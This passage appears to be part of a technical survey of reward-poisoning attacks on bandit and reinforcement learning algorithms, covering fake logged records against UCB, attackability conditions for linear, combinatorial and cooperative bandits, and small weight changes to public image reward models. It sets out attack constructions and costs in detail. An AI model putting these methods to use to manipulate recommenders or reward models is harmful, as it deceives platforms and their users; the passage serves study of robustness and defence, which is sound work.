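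Each rival's index must stay below r_min + ρ. If nearly all of a rival's records are fake ones at r_min, its average is about r_min, so its bonus must be at most ρ:

3σ√(log T / N) ≤ ρ, and therefore N ≥ 9σ² log T / ρ².

With K − 1 rivals, the total number of fake records is approximately

C(ρ) = Tρ/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ².

A larger ρ requires more praise for the target but fewer bad records for the rivals. At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

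T/R = 18σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ³, and therefore ρ = (18Rσ²(K − 1) log T / T)^(1/3).

Multiplying the first equation by ρ shows that Tρ/R is exactly twice 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ². Two thirds of the fake records therefore promote the target, and the remaining third is divided among all the rivals. The total is

(3/2) · Tρ/R = 3 · (9σ²(K − 1)T² log T / 4R²)^(1/3),

which is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3).

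### Why no cheaper attack exists

The two requirements also give a lower bound. Suppose an attack puts n records on the target and M on all the rivals together. The target can then stand at most about nR/T above r_min at the end of the run, and the rivals need at least 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ² records between them. Eliminating ρ gives, to leading order,

n²M ≥ 9σ²(K − 1)T² log T / R².

For a fixed total n + M, the left side of the inequality is largest when n is two thirds of the total, so any other split needs a larger total to satisfy it. Zeng and colleagues make this argument rigorous and prove that, with high probability, no successful attack on UCB can have a smaller total to leading order. Any attack that achieves this minimum must also divide its records two to one.

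An attack that uses slightly more records than the minimum can divide them quite differently. By the same inequality, an even split needs only about 6% more records than the best split. But if only a tenth of the records promote the target, the attack needs about 2.5 times the minimum, and the total grows without limit as that share approaches zero.

The two-to-one split depends on how the algorithm explores. Thompson sampling gives the same ratio because the spread of its random draws also shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the arm's count. The ε-greedy algorithm makes random pulls on a fixed schedule that fake records cannot reduce. The attacker instead has to offset the rewards that each rival might earn from those pulls, which takes a number of records proportional to 1/ρ. Half of the records therefore go to the target in Zeng and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy.

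### Sublinear need not mean small

For click data, with rewards between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives ρ ≈ 0.082 over a million rounds with ten arms. The attacker needs about 82,000 fake clicks on the target and 41,000 fake non-clicks on the rivals, or about 4,600 per rival. Together these make about 124,000 records, 12% of the horizon. The exact counts in the paper's construction are roughly 90,000 and 36,000, because ρ isn't negligible compared with R.

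In the paper's notation T includes the fake records, so about 876,000 real visits remain, and each fake record buys the attacker about seven of them. The cost is sublinear in T, but the share of fake records falls slowly as T grows:

| Horizon T | Height ρ | Fake records for the target | Fake records for the rivals | Share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.167 | 16,700 | 8,400 | 25% |
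| 1 million | 0.082 | 82,000 | 41,000 | 12% |
| 10 million | 0.040 | 403,000 | 201,000 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 0.009 | 9.4 million | 4.7 million | 1.4% |

The share falls below 1% only when the run lasts about 3 billion rounds. An attack can therefore be efficient by the usual definition but impractical for anyone without a large network of fake accounts.

The attack needs far fewer added records if the target is reasonably popular. Suppose the attacker is sure that the target's mean is 0.5 above r_min. It then needs to add only one record for the target and enough records for each rival to bring that rival's bonus below 0.5. That takes about 124 records per rival and about 1,100 in total, or 0.1% of a million rounds. When the target's mean is a fixed distance above r_min, the number of added records is of order K log T. The case that needs many more records begins when that distance falls to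 about (K log T / T)^(1/3), which is 0.052 in this example.

But the attacker has to be sure of the target's mean, so the construction uses a lower confidence bound, which is the target's average in the genuine log minus 2β. With five genuine records per arm and δ = 0.05, 2β is about 1.97, nearly twice the reward range. The construction therefore treats every target as if its mean were r_min, and an attacker who follows it needs the full 126,000 or so fake records even for a popular target. For a target with an average of 0.5, the bound rises above zero only after about 130 genuine records. An attacker who knows from another source that the target is popular can use fewer fake records.

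An attacker needs more fake records when the rivals have genuine ones, because the genuine rewards keep the rivals' averages up. If a rival has 1,000 genuine records with an average of 0.6, holding its index below 0.082 takes about 14,800 zeros, compared with 4,600 if it has none. Zeng and colleagues' results on how many fake records are needed, and how to divide them among the arms, assume that each arm has only a small, fixed number of genuine records. Their results don't show how a richer log would change the best split, since more genuine records make averages harder to move but also shrink the bonuses the attacker must overcome.

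### The worst-rated film on MovieLens

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack with these settings on MovieLens. They treated ratings of four stars or more as 1 and all others as 0. Their target was *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669. Its mean of about 0.016 was the lowest above zero in the data set. The rivals were the most frequently rated of the other films. Each film began with five genuine records, and they drew its later rewards at random from its actual ratings.

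UCB recommended *Glitter* in every round after deployment, in every repetition and for every horizon T and number of arms tested. As T grew, the number of fake records approached the theoretical minimum, and the share of those records that promoted *Glitter* approached two thirds.

They compared this with an attacker who can set the reward to zero whenever UCB pulls a rival but leaves the target's rewards unchanged. Over a million rounds, UCB still pulled rivals nearly half the time. Setting a rival's rewards to zero can only make it look 0.016 worse than *Glitter*, so UCB needs very many pulls to tell them apart. By a rough calculation, each of the nine rivals gets about 53,000 pulls, or nearly half the run in total.

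The observation-free attack has a similar problem, because the amount of corruption it needs is proportional to 1/μ². At *Glitter*'s mean, K log T / μ² is about 510,000, more than half the horizon. If the target's mean is zero, the expression is undefined, but the attack on the log still works.

These results assume a site that trusts every record in its log. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that sites could discount, filter or audit old records, at the risk of losing some of the benefit of starting with data. A site that did so might well notice this attack, because *Glitter* would have five genuine ratings and about 90,000 fake ones, all positive.

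## When all arms share one parameter

When an algorithm estimates each arm separately, an attacker can lower its estimates for rival arms without changing its estimate for the target. In the model that Wang and colleagues study, each arm a has its own feature vector xₐ but all arms share one parameter, so a false reward for a rival can also change LinUCB's prediction for the target. In some environments, this prevents an attacker from steering LinUCB to the target while keeping the total change to the rewards sublinear in the number of rounds.

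### Three arms that resist an attack

Their example has two features and a true parameter of (1, 1). The target arm is (0, 1), with an expected reward of 1. Suppose first that the only rival is (1, 2), with an expected reward of 3. Whenever the algorithm pulls the rival, the attacker can report a reward as if the parameter were (−2, 1). Under this false parameter the target's expected reward is still 1, so the attacker doesn't have to alter it, and the rival's falls to 0. (The slides in which Wang and colleagues present the example give −1, but 1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 0.)

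Suppose we add a third arm, (−1, 2), with a true expected reward of 1. A false parameter that leaves the target's reward at 1 must have the form (a, 1), which gives the rivals rewards of 2 + a and 2 − a. The first is below 1 only if a is less than −1, and the second only if a is greater than 1, so no such parameter makes the target best.

The attacker could instead report rewards that no single parameter would produce, such as −10 for both rivals. Suppose λ = 1 and LinUCB has 100 target records with a reward of 1 and one record of −10 for each rival. Ridge regression then estimates the parameter as about (0, 0.55), which predicts 0.55 for the target and 1.10 for each rival. The false rewards lower all three predictions, but each rival's is still twice the target's. The rivals would stop looking better than the target only if the two false rewards added up to −50 or less. With a million target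 records, the sum would have to be −500,000 or less.

### The attackability program

Wang and colleagues turned the search for a false parameter into an optimisation problem. Let x̃ be the target's feature vector, θ* the true parameter and r = ⟨x̃, θ*⟩ the target's true expected reward. The attacker looks for a false parameter θ′ that solves

maximise ε

subject to ⟨x̃, θ′⟩ = r,

⟨xₐ, θ′⟩ ≤ r − ε for every rival a,

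‖θ′‖ ≤ 1.

The maximum, ε*, is the attackability index, and the theorem is:

The environment is attackable for this target if and only if ε* > 0.

The first constraint keeps the target's rewards unchanged, because changing them by a constant amount each round would make the total change grow linearly with the number of rounds. The last constraint limits the false parameter to the maximum length that the model allows for the true one. The objective and all the other constraints are linear, and this last constraint is a convex quadratic, so standard software can compute the index.

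If ε* is positive, the attacker can use the solution θ′ to alter the rewards. Whenever the algorithm pulls a rival, the attacker replaces its expected reward with ⟨xₐ, θ′⟩ and keeps the noise. Wang and colleagues call this the oracle null space attack, because θ′ differs from θ* only in directions perpendicular to the target's vector. The altered rewards are those of an ordinary linear bandit with parameter θ′, in which the target's expected reward is at least ε* higher than any rival's. They don't drift as they do under ACE, so the algorithm's regret guarantee still applies. Each rival pull adds at least ε* to the regret, and if all vectors have length at most 1, the attacker changes the reward by at most 2. For an algorithm with regret R(T), the expected total change to the rewards is therefore at most 2R(T)/ε*. For LinUCB this is of order √T/ε*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

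### The condition in terms of arm vectors

The index has a simple geometric meaning if we drop the limit on the length of θ′. The following derivation uses linear programming duality.

Suppose that some weighted average of the rivals' vectors is a multiple of the target's, so that Σ λₐxₐ = c·x̃ with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Under any θ′ that leaves the target's reward at r, the same weighted average of the rivals' rewards is c·r. At least one rival then has a reward of c·r or more, and the target's lead is at most (1 − c)·r. Duality guarantees that the smallest of these upper bounds is exact:

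ε* = the minimum of (1 − c)·r over all weighted averages of rival vectors that equal c·x̃.

If no weighted average of the rivals is a multiple of x̃, the attacker can make the lead as large as they like. Without the length limit, the theorem therefore classes an environment as unattackable exactly when, for some weights and some number c,

Σ λₐxₐ = c·x̃ and c·r ≥ r.

If the target's reward is positive, the second part means c is at least 1. Geometrically, the rivals' convex hull touches the ray that starts at the target's vector and points away from the origin. In the three-arm example, the average of (1, 2) and (−1, 2) is (0, 2), which is twice the target's vector, so c = 2, c·r = 2 and the index is −1.

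The table shows what happens when the third arm moves while the target stays at (0, 1) and the other rival stays at (1, 2). The last column uses a true parameter of (1, −1), which makes the target's reward −1.

| Third arm | Average of the rivals | c | Index if r = 1 | Index if r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

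The same three vectors can be safe or vulnerable depending on the sign of the target's reward. Rivals with longer vectors on either side of the target keep it from winning when its reward is positive, but their length makes them look worse than the target when its reward is negative.

An ordinary bandit with K independent arms is the special case in which the arm vectors are (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on. Every weighted average of the rivals has a zero in the target's position and a positive entry somewhere else, so it can't be a multiple of the target's vector. The attacker can lower each rival's reward without affecting the other arms, which is why Liu and Shroff could attack any such environment with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The same argument covers contextual bandits with a separate parameter for each arm. More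 generally, if the vectors have no special alignment, the rivals can block the target only when there are more arms than features. The three-arm example in two dimensions is the smallest such case.

The length limit can also protect a target. The parameters in the example are all longer than 1, so they have to be scaled down to fit the program, for instance by dividing them by √5. Suppose that (1, 2) is the only rival and the true parameter is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. Leaving the target's reward unchanged fixes the second entry of θ′ at 0.71, and the first can't go below −0.71. The rival's reward is then at least 1.41 − 0.71, so the attacker can only force a tie. This protection is less dependable than the geometric kind because LinUCB's ridge estimate isn't subject to the limit, so false rewards based on a longer parameter may still mislead it.

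### Why ordinary LinUCB resists

Suppose the geometric condition holds with a negative index, but an attack on LinUCB still succeeds at sublinear cost. Late in the run, LinUCB has pulled the target in nearly every round, and most of those rewards are genuine. There are almost T target records and only a few rival records, so LinUCB's prediction for the target must be close to r, and the target's exploration bonus is close to zero.

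LinUCB computes all its predictions from the same estimate θ̂, so the weighted average of the rivals' predictions is exactly c times the target's prediction, or about c·r. At least one rival therefore has a predicted reward of about c·r or more, which is higher than r, and its bonus raises its index further. LinUCB pulls that rival, which contradicts the assumption that it has settled on the target. If it had settled on the target, θ̂ would satisfy the program's constraints with an ε close to 0, which is impossible because the maximum ε is negative.

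LinUCB resists the attack because it assumes, correctly in this environment, that all arms share one parameter. It has no special defence against false data, and an algorithm that ignores the features loses this protection. Ordinary UCB, for example, is also a no-regret algorithm for the three arms in the example, but Jun and colleagues' attack would steer it to the target by changing the rewards by a total of order log T. Wang and colleagues describe attackability as a property of the environment and not of the algorithm, which fits their definition because it requires every no-regret algorithm to be vulnerable. An environment is therefore "unattackable" if at least one no-regret algorithm resists, and a site benefits only if it runs such an algorithm.

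The theorem also classes environments with an index of exactly 0 as unattackable. This is right when c = 1, because the target then lies in the rivals' convex hull and LinUCB never gives it the strictly highest upper confidence bound. It appears to be wrong when the index is 0 because the target's true reward is 0. Suppose the same three arms have a true parameter of (1, 0), which gives rewards of 0 for the target and 1 and −1 for the rivals. The attacker reports rewards as if the parameter were (0, −δ), so the target's reward becomes −δ and each rival's becomes −2δ, which makes the target best by δ. Lowering the target's reward adds δT to the attack cost over the run, and the rival pulls add about √T/δ. With δ = T^(−1/4), both terms are of order T^(3/4), so the attack succeeds at sublinear cost. Ma and Zhou's attack on Exp3 also changes the target's feedback by an amount that shrinks as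 the horizon grows.

### How this differs from the condition for context attacks

Garcelon and colleagues' hull condition also compares the target with weighted averages of its rivals, but it swaps the roles of features and parameters. The attacker chooses a false context, and the condition averages parameters from LinUCB's confidence set for each arm. The attackability program instead averages the arms' features, and the attacker chooses a false parameter.

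The hull condition determines whether an attacker can change the choice in a given round, and the answer may change in the next round because the ellipsoids move and shrink. The attackability index concerns the whole run and depends on the arm vectors and the target's true reward, which do not change as the algorithm collects data.

The number c appears only because changing the target's rewards would make the attacker's total changes too large. If changes to the target's rewards didn't count, the target would only have to lie outside the rivals' convex hull, as in Garcelon and colleagues' theorem with ellipsoids shrunk to points. The target in the three-arm example passes this weaker test, because a false parameter of (0, −1) gives it a reward of −1 and each rival a reward of −2. But the attacker would have to lower the target's reward by 2 in nearly every round.

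*Learning to Attack* uses "attackability" for a third quantity, which applies to a single visitor. It compares the reward gap between the best arm and the target with 2Lε, where ε is the largest permitted change to the context and L limits how fast rewards vary with the context. A change of ε can lower the best arm's reward by at most Lε and raise the target's by at most Lε, so it cannot close a gap wider than 2Lε.

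### Attacking without knowing the parameter

The program uses θ* only to calculate the target's true reward r, so an attacker who knows the arm vectors is missing only r. In the first stage of Wang and colleagues' two-stage attack, which lasts T₁ rounds, the attacker collects rewards and estimates θ*. The attacker then solves the program with the estimate and stops if the index isn't positive. Otherwise, in the second stage, the attacker alters the rivals' rewards to match θ′ and compensates for the first-stage rewards, which are still in the algorithm's data and don't fit θ′.

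| Algorithm | First stage T₁ | Attack cost | Rival pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| Robust Phase Elimination | T^(2/5) | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) |

These orders of magnitude leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards, only raises the exponent of T from 3/4 to 4/5. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(4/5) is about 63,000, compared with 1,000 for the √T of an attacker who knows the parameter. In numerical experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that the attack was effective and required little total manipulation.

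A longer first stage improves the estimate of the target's value but leaves more early rewards for the second stage to counteract. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, analyse a similar two-stage attack, and the main terms in their cost bound are √(T·T₁) and T/√T₁. The first term grows with the number of early rewards to counteract. The second reflects the estimation error, which is of order 1/√T₁ and affects all the remaining rounds. The two terms are equal at T₁ = √T, where both are T^(3/4).

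### Choices that overlap

Arms can also be linked by shared components. In a combinatorial bandit, each choice is a set of basic items, such as the roads that make up a route, and the algorithm learns about each item separately. In *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023) found a condition for whether such an environment is attackable. Their attacker leaves the target set's items alone and reports the worst possible outcome for every other item. The environment is attackable if the target's true expected reward is higher than the best reward any other set would then have, and not attackable if it is lower. They leave out the case where the two are equal because the result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

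Suppose an algorithm has to find the cheapest route and each road costs between 0 and 1. The target route has three roads that cost 0.9 each, or 2.7 in total. A rival route has two other roads, so it costs only 2 even if the attacker always reports the maximum cost for both. The attacker therefore can't make the algorithm settle on the target without also falsifying the target's costs in nearly every round. This can't happen if the algorithm chooses a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects every point in a network without loops. All spanning trees of a network have the same number of links, so swapping a target link for one with the maximum cost never makes the tree cheaper, and the gap is never negative. The same holds for algorithms that choose a short list of items for a user to scan, as long as the attacker doesn't care about the order of the list.

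Balasubramanian and colleagues tested routes on a network of 1,892 nodes and 7,052 links from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They chose 100 target routes that their condition classifies as unattackable and another 100 at random. For the random targets, the number of target pulls grew linearly and the attack cost grew sublinearly. For the unattackable targets, the cost grew linearly and the number of target pulls hardly grew.

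A network can contain exponentially many routes, so an attack whose cost grows with the number of routes would be useless even if that cost were sublinear in T. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require the bounds to be polynomial in the number of items. Under this stricter definition, the attacker's knowledge can determine whether an attack is possible, whereas in Wang and colleagues' linear model it only affects the cost.

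The proof uses n pairs of items, each with an a item and a b item. The attacker would accept any pair as the target, but only one pair beats a safe option with a fixed reward. An attacker who knows which pair that is can promote it with little manipulation, but one who doesn't must get the algorithm to try the pairs in turn. Before each trial, the attacker has to make that pair's b item look good and all the other b items look bad, because a large set containing every b item would otherwise win. The attacker must then reverse the false impression of the next b item, which every earlier trial has made harder to change. Each reversal takes many times more rounds than the last, so the total number of rounds is exponential in n. This result is for a UCB algorithm on a specially constructed problem. For spanning trees and short lists, the attacker can pick almost any target without knowing the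 environment.

### Learners that share data

An algorithm can also receive genuine data from other learners. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies several UCB learners that pool their observations of independent arms. If every learner can pull every arm, pooling helps the attacker, who can steer all the learners by altering the rewards of one. A total change of order K log T is enough, regardless of the number of learners.

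The attack can fail if the learners have different arms. Suppose that learner 1 can pull arms 1, 2 and 3, while learner 2 can pull only arms 1 and 2. The attacker wants learner 1 to pull arm 3, which is the worst. Learner 2 has to pull arm 1 or arm 2 in every round, and it shares the rewards with learner 1. The attacker therefore has to keep falsifying learner 2's rewards, and the total change to the rewards grows linearly with the number of rounds.

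Zuo and colleagues therefore also consider the weaker goal of giving linear regret to as many learners as possible. Even then, learners can conflict. If learner 1 has arms 1 and 2, and learner 2 has arms 2 and 3, then misleading learner 1 means making it pull arm 2 nearly all the time. Learner 2 then learns from the genuine rewards of those pulls that arm 2 is its best arm. Two learners conflict if removing both of their best arms would leave either of them with nothing to pull. Using this rule, the attacker can choose a group of learners to mislead while keeping the total manipulation logarithmic.

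### Decisions in several steps

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this work to reinforcement learning, where each action also affects the next situation, or state. They use linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in the features of the current state and action. An episode has H steps. The attacker wants the algorithm to follow a target policy, which specifies an action for each state.

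Their program is the same as before, except that it compares actions by their Q-values, the immediate reward plus the expected reward from the rest of the episode. The target action must have the highest Q-value by at least ε in every state that the target policy can reach, and the rewards for the target actions must stay unchanged. When H = 1, the condition reduces to Wang and colleagues'. Rangi and colleagues constructed an unattackable two-step example, which has an index of −0.1.

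Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also class an index of 0 as robust, but their argument for that case covers only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged, so it doesn't rule out the small, shrinking changes described above. Their bound of order T^(3/4) for an attacker who doesn't know the environment assumes that the first stage makes the target policy look best, that the second stage finds suitable penalties for other actions, and that the attacker can offset the early false rewards within a fixed total. If either stage fails its test, the procedure returns "non-attackable", although they acknowledge that another attack might still work.

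They tested the program on three standard control tasks. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run forwards, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In Mountain-Car, the attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill. In Pendulum, the attacker wanted the pendulum held out sideways instead of upright. None of these tasks is linear, so a neural network first learned an approximate linear representation of each. For each task, they collected 100 representations that the program classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as robust, and ran each one for up to 20,000 episodes.

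| Task | Classed as vulnerable: attacker's goal achieved | Classed as robust: attacker's goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but the attack succeeded in 7% to 12% of the cases that the program had classed as robust. The classification also varied between training runs on the same task, because each run produced a different representation. The index therefore describes a learned representation, not the robot or the car. This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the index predicts attack success in the original environments, and the paper says elsewhere that its guarantees may not carry over to them. An operator relying on the index would have to recompute it after each retraining, for every target policy that an attacker might choose.

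## Altering the reward model that scores the data

When a bandit's rewards come from a reward model, an attacker who changes the model's weights once can change every reward in the run. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies how small that change can be.

Each arm of their bandit is an image generator, and the operator already has a log of images from each one. When the algorithm pulls an arm, the reward model scores the next image in that arm's log. Many such reward models can be downloaded free, weights included, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The attacker changes the weights before the run but can't change the images or the algorithm. The usual goal is to keep the algorithm away from the best generator, although the attacker can also dictate a whole sequence of choices. The attack cost is the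 Euclidean norm of the weight change, so it doesn't add up from round to round as it does when the attacker alters rewards.

### From a desired choice to a constraint

Suppose the reward is linear, so that an image with feature vector x gets the score ⟨w, x⟩. The attacker replaces the weights w with w + δ. Let x̄ᵢ be the average feature vector of the images the algorithm has seen so far from arm i. The version of UCB in this paper then gives arm i the index

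⟨w + δ, x̄ᵢ⟩ + √(2 log t / Nᵢ).

To make UCB prefer arm a to arm j in a given round, the attacker needs

⟨δ, x̄ₐ − x̄ⱼ⟩ > g,

where g is the amount by which j's index would exceed a's with the genuine weights. The attacker can calculate g and both averages before the run starts, but only by knowing the original weights, the logged images and their order, and the algorithm's exact formula. UCB makes no random choices, so these determine the whole run.

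Each constraint is linear in δ, so the attacker can find the smallest δ that satisfies all of them by solving a quadratic program, as with altered logged rewards. The variables are now the changes to the reward model's d weights, which all records share, rather than a separate change for each record.

With a single constraint, the solution has a closed form. The smallest δ points in the direction of v = x̄ₐ − x̄ⱼ and has norm g/‖v‖. If the gap g is 0.5 and v has length √d, this norm is 0.5/√d, which is 0.05 for d = 100 and 0.005 for d = 10,000. For example, when every entry of v is 1 or −1, the attacker changes each of 100 weights by 0.005, or each of 10,000 weights by 0.00005, and the effects add up to 0.5 in both cases.

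### Three versions of the attack

In the full-trajectory attack, the attacker picks an arm for every round after the initial pulls. That arm has to beat all K − 1 others, which gives (T − K)(K − 1) constraints. The trajectory-free attack only keeps the algorithm from pulling the best arm. The attacker picks one inferior arm per round, in rotation, and requires it to beat the best arm, which gives T − K constraints. With five arms and 1,000 rounds, the full-trajectory attack has 3,980 constraints and the trajectory-free attack has 995. The solving time includes a term that grows as the cube of this number, so the full-trajectory attack can take much longer to solve.

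The third version, the online score-aware (OSA) attack, adds constraints only as they become necessary. The attacker simulates the run and does nothing while UCB chooses inferior arms. When UCB is about to choose the best arm, the attacker adds a constraint requiring the runner-up to score higher, solves the program again and continues. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, the number of constraints grew only about as fast as log T.

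Neither shortcut guarantees success when there are three or more arms. In the trajectory-free attack, UCB may pull an inferior arm other than the one the attacker named, and the pull counts in later rounds then differ from those in the constraints. In the OSA attack, a late change to δ can alter choices in earlier rounds. The attacker can easily correct these failures by rerunning the simulation with the final weights and repairing any round that went wrong.

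### The effect of dimension

Hosseini and colleagues prove two results about high-dimensional data. The first is that all three attacks are feasible with probability 1 if each arm's features vary in every direction and d > (T − K)(K − 1).

The proof has a gap. It includes the claim that the constraint vectors are linearly independent, which can't be true with three or more arms unless the run is very short. In a run of 100 rounds with three arms, all 194 constraint vectors are linear combinations of the feature vectors of the 99 images that the algorithm receives before its last choice, so at most 99 of the 194 are independent.

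The attack is still feasible, and it needs fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. If features have a continuous distribution and d is at least T − 1, the feature vectors of the T − 1 images are almost certainly linearly independent, so the attacker can give each image any score. The attacker can then rank the arms' averages by how soon the planned sequence calls for each arm, with gaps too large for the exploration bonuses to change the order. Each newly scored image moves its arm to the right place in the ranking. With five arms and d = 1,000, the published condition covers runs of up to 254 rounds, while the condition that d is at least T − 1 covers up to 1,001.

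The second theorem concerns the size of the change. It assumes the following:

- The reward is linear and w has length 1.
- Every arm's mean feature vector has length 1. Its inner product with w is 1 for the best arm and 0 for the others.
- Within each arm, the features are independent of one another and have variance 1.
- d is greater than 2 and at least KT.

With probability at least 1 − 2/d, the smallest full-trajectory change then has a norm of at most order

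√(T³ log T · log d / (K d)).

For a fixed number of rounds, this falls as 1/√d, ignoring the logarithm. Hosseini and colleagues say that the assumptions about means and weights only simplify the notation. The proof also assumes that the planned sequence plays each arm at most about T/K times.

The bound is a very loose guide to actual sizes. If the unstated constant is 1, the bound is about 38 for 100 rounds, three arms and 10,000 features, while the original weight vector has length 1. The bound falls to 0.1 only at about 3.4 billion features.

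The proof also depends on solving the constraints as equations, which would mean that all arms tie in every round. With three or more arms this is generally impossible, because the bonuses of two unpulled arms with different counts grow at different speeds. The 1/√d rate doesn't depend on this step. Under the theorem's assumptions, the images' feature vectors are nearly perpendicular and have length about √d when d is large, so changing the images' scores by a vector c takes a weight change of size about ‖c‖/√d. For three or more arms, the proof doesn't establish how the norm grows with T.

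### Many constraints at once

If the constraint vectors were all perpendicular and had length √d, satisfying m constraints with gaps of 0.5 would take a change of norm 0.5√m/√d. At d = 10,000, satisfying a hundred constraints would take a change of norm 0.05, ten times the norm needed for one.

Real constraints overlap, which can make the required change to the data much smaller or much larger. Suppose two constraint vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.99. Shifting both scores by 0.5 in the same direction takes almost no more change than shifting one. But raising one score by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 takes 14 times as large a change as one constraint alone, because the attacker can move the scores apart only by using the small difference between the two vectors.

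An attack that dictates every choice leads to conflicts of this kind. Late in a run, one more image hardly changes an arm's average, so the attacker needs an extreme score for that image to force UCB to switch arms. The OSA attack mostly avoids these conflicts because nearly all its constraints push the best arm down.

### Why random changes fail

A random change is spread over all d directions, so if v has length √d, a random δ of norm ρ typically shifts the gap by only about ρ, and half the time in the wrong direction. At d = 10,000, a targeted change of norm 0.005 shifts the gap by 0.5, while a random change of the same norm shifts it by about 0.005. A random change would have to be 100 times as large to have a comparable effect on one constraint, and it would still satisfy the other constraints only by luck.

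Research on image classifiers found the same contrast for noise added to the inputs. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated at least 15 times as much random noise as targeted noise. Fawzi's *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too curved.

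When Hosseini and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's weights, the attack success rate stayed near 25% across a wide range of norms. It was also about 25% when the weights were unchanged, so the rates below should be compared with about 25%, not with zero. Hosseini and colleagues don't define the success rate precisely.

### Neural networks

Most reward models in use are neural networks. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative, so the final score isn't a linear function of the weights. Hosseini and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation:

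score with weights θ + δ ≈ score with weights θ + ⟨gradient, δ⟩.

The gradient lists how fast the image's score changes as each weight changes. It replaces the image's features in the constraints, which keep the same form. The relevant dimension becomes the number of weights, which is usually far larger than the number of inputs. A network with 100 inputs and one layer of 750 hidden units has 75,750 weights, excluding biases. A trajectory-free attack on 100 rounds and three arms has 97 constraints.

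Neural tangent kernel theory justifies the linear approximation by showing that very wide networks with random initial weights behave almost linearly when their weights change slightly. In tests with one hidden layer and 100 rounds, the attack always succeeded when the layer had more than 750 units. Narrower networks were harder to attack because the approximation was less accurate. The theory doesn't directly cover a trained network from a public repository, and the theorem on the norm covers only linear rewards. But the attacker can check any proposed change by running the altered network on the log.

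### Experiments on image evaluators

On synthetic data, all three versions of the attack succeeded against UCB in every test, with both linear and ReLU reward models. OSA was by far the fastest to compute. With 100 rounds and three arms, the Euclidean norm of the change to the weights and the largest change to any single weight both fell quickly as the dimension grew. OSA's changes were slightly larger than the optimal ones in low dimensions and almost the same size in high dimensions.

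For a more realistic test, Hosseini and colleagues used five image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3 and Openjourney. They took 30 random prompts from the GenAI-Bench benchmark and generated 100 images per prompt with each generator. Two reward models from Hugging Face scored the images. ImageReward rates how well an image matches its prompt, and the LAION aesthetic model rates how attractive it is. The attacker could change only a small subset of each reward model's weights.

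For about 80% of prompts, the success rate was between 90% and 100%. In one example with the aesthetic model, UCB settled on Stable Diffusion 3 with the original weights and on Openjourney with the altered ones. The paper gives no norms for the changes to the two reward models, so its claim that they are imperceptible relies on the synthetic results.

The attack also had a 100% success rate against two other common algorithms, explore-then-commit and ε-greedy. Explore-then-commit tries every arm a fixed number of times and then stays with the one with the highest average reward. It should be especially easy to mislead, because a single constraint at the moment of commitment is enough to rule out the best arm. ε-greedy explores at random, so an attacker must know its random draws to predict exactly which images it will see.

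Two algorithms designed to withstand corrupted rewards did no better. With 1,000 features and three or five arms, the attack succeeded every time against both Fast–Slow and a version of UCB that discards extreme rewards before averaging. The norms were about 0.3 and 0.2. These algorithms rely on most feedback being genuine or the total corruption being limited, but an altered reward model can distort every score.

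### Dependence on particular images

The 1/√d effect comes mostly from the peculiarities of individual images, not from lasting differences between generators. As a rough illustration under the theorem's assumptions, suppose there are three arms and 100 rounds, and the attacker wants to keep UCB from returning to the best generator after its initial pull. By the end, UCB has drawn one image from the best generator and about 49 from each of the others. The best generator's expected score is higher by 1 and its bonus is higher by about 2.6, so the attacker has to offset a total advantage of about 3.6.

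The attacker can do this almost entirely by lowering the score of that one image. Its feature vector has length about √d, and nearly all of that length is random variation that other images don't share. At d = 10,000, a change of norm 0.036 lowers the image's score by about 3.5 but typically shifts the score of a new image by only about 0.04.

If the attacker doesn't know which image will come first, the change to the reward model has to work for all the generator's logged images. If the operator generates new images for the run, the change has to rely on the difference between the generators' mean feature vectors, which has length √2 regardless of the number of features. With 100 logged images per generator, and ignoring noise in the original scores, the required norms are roughly as follows.

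| What the attacker knows | Norm at d = 10,000 | Norm at d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The logged images and their order | 0.036 | 0.0036 |
| The logged images but not their order | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Only each generator's mean features | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An attacker who only wanted to make a rival equal to the best generator on new images would still need a change of norm 0.71, which is not small for a weight vector of length 1.

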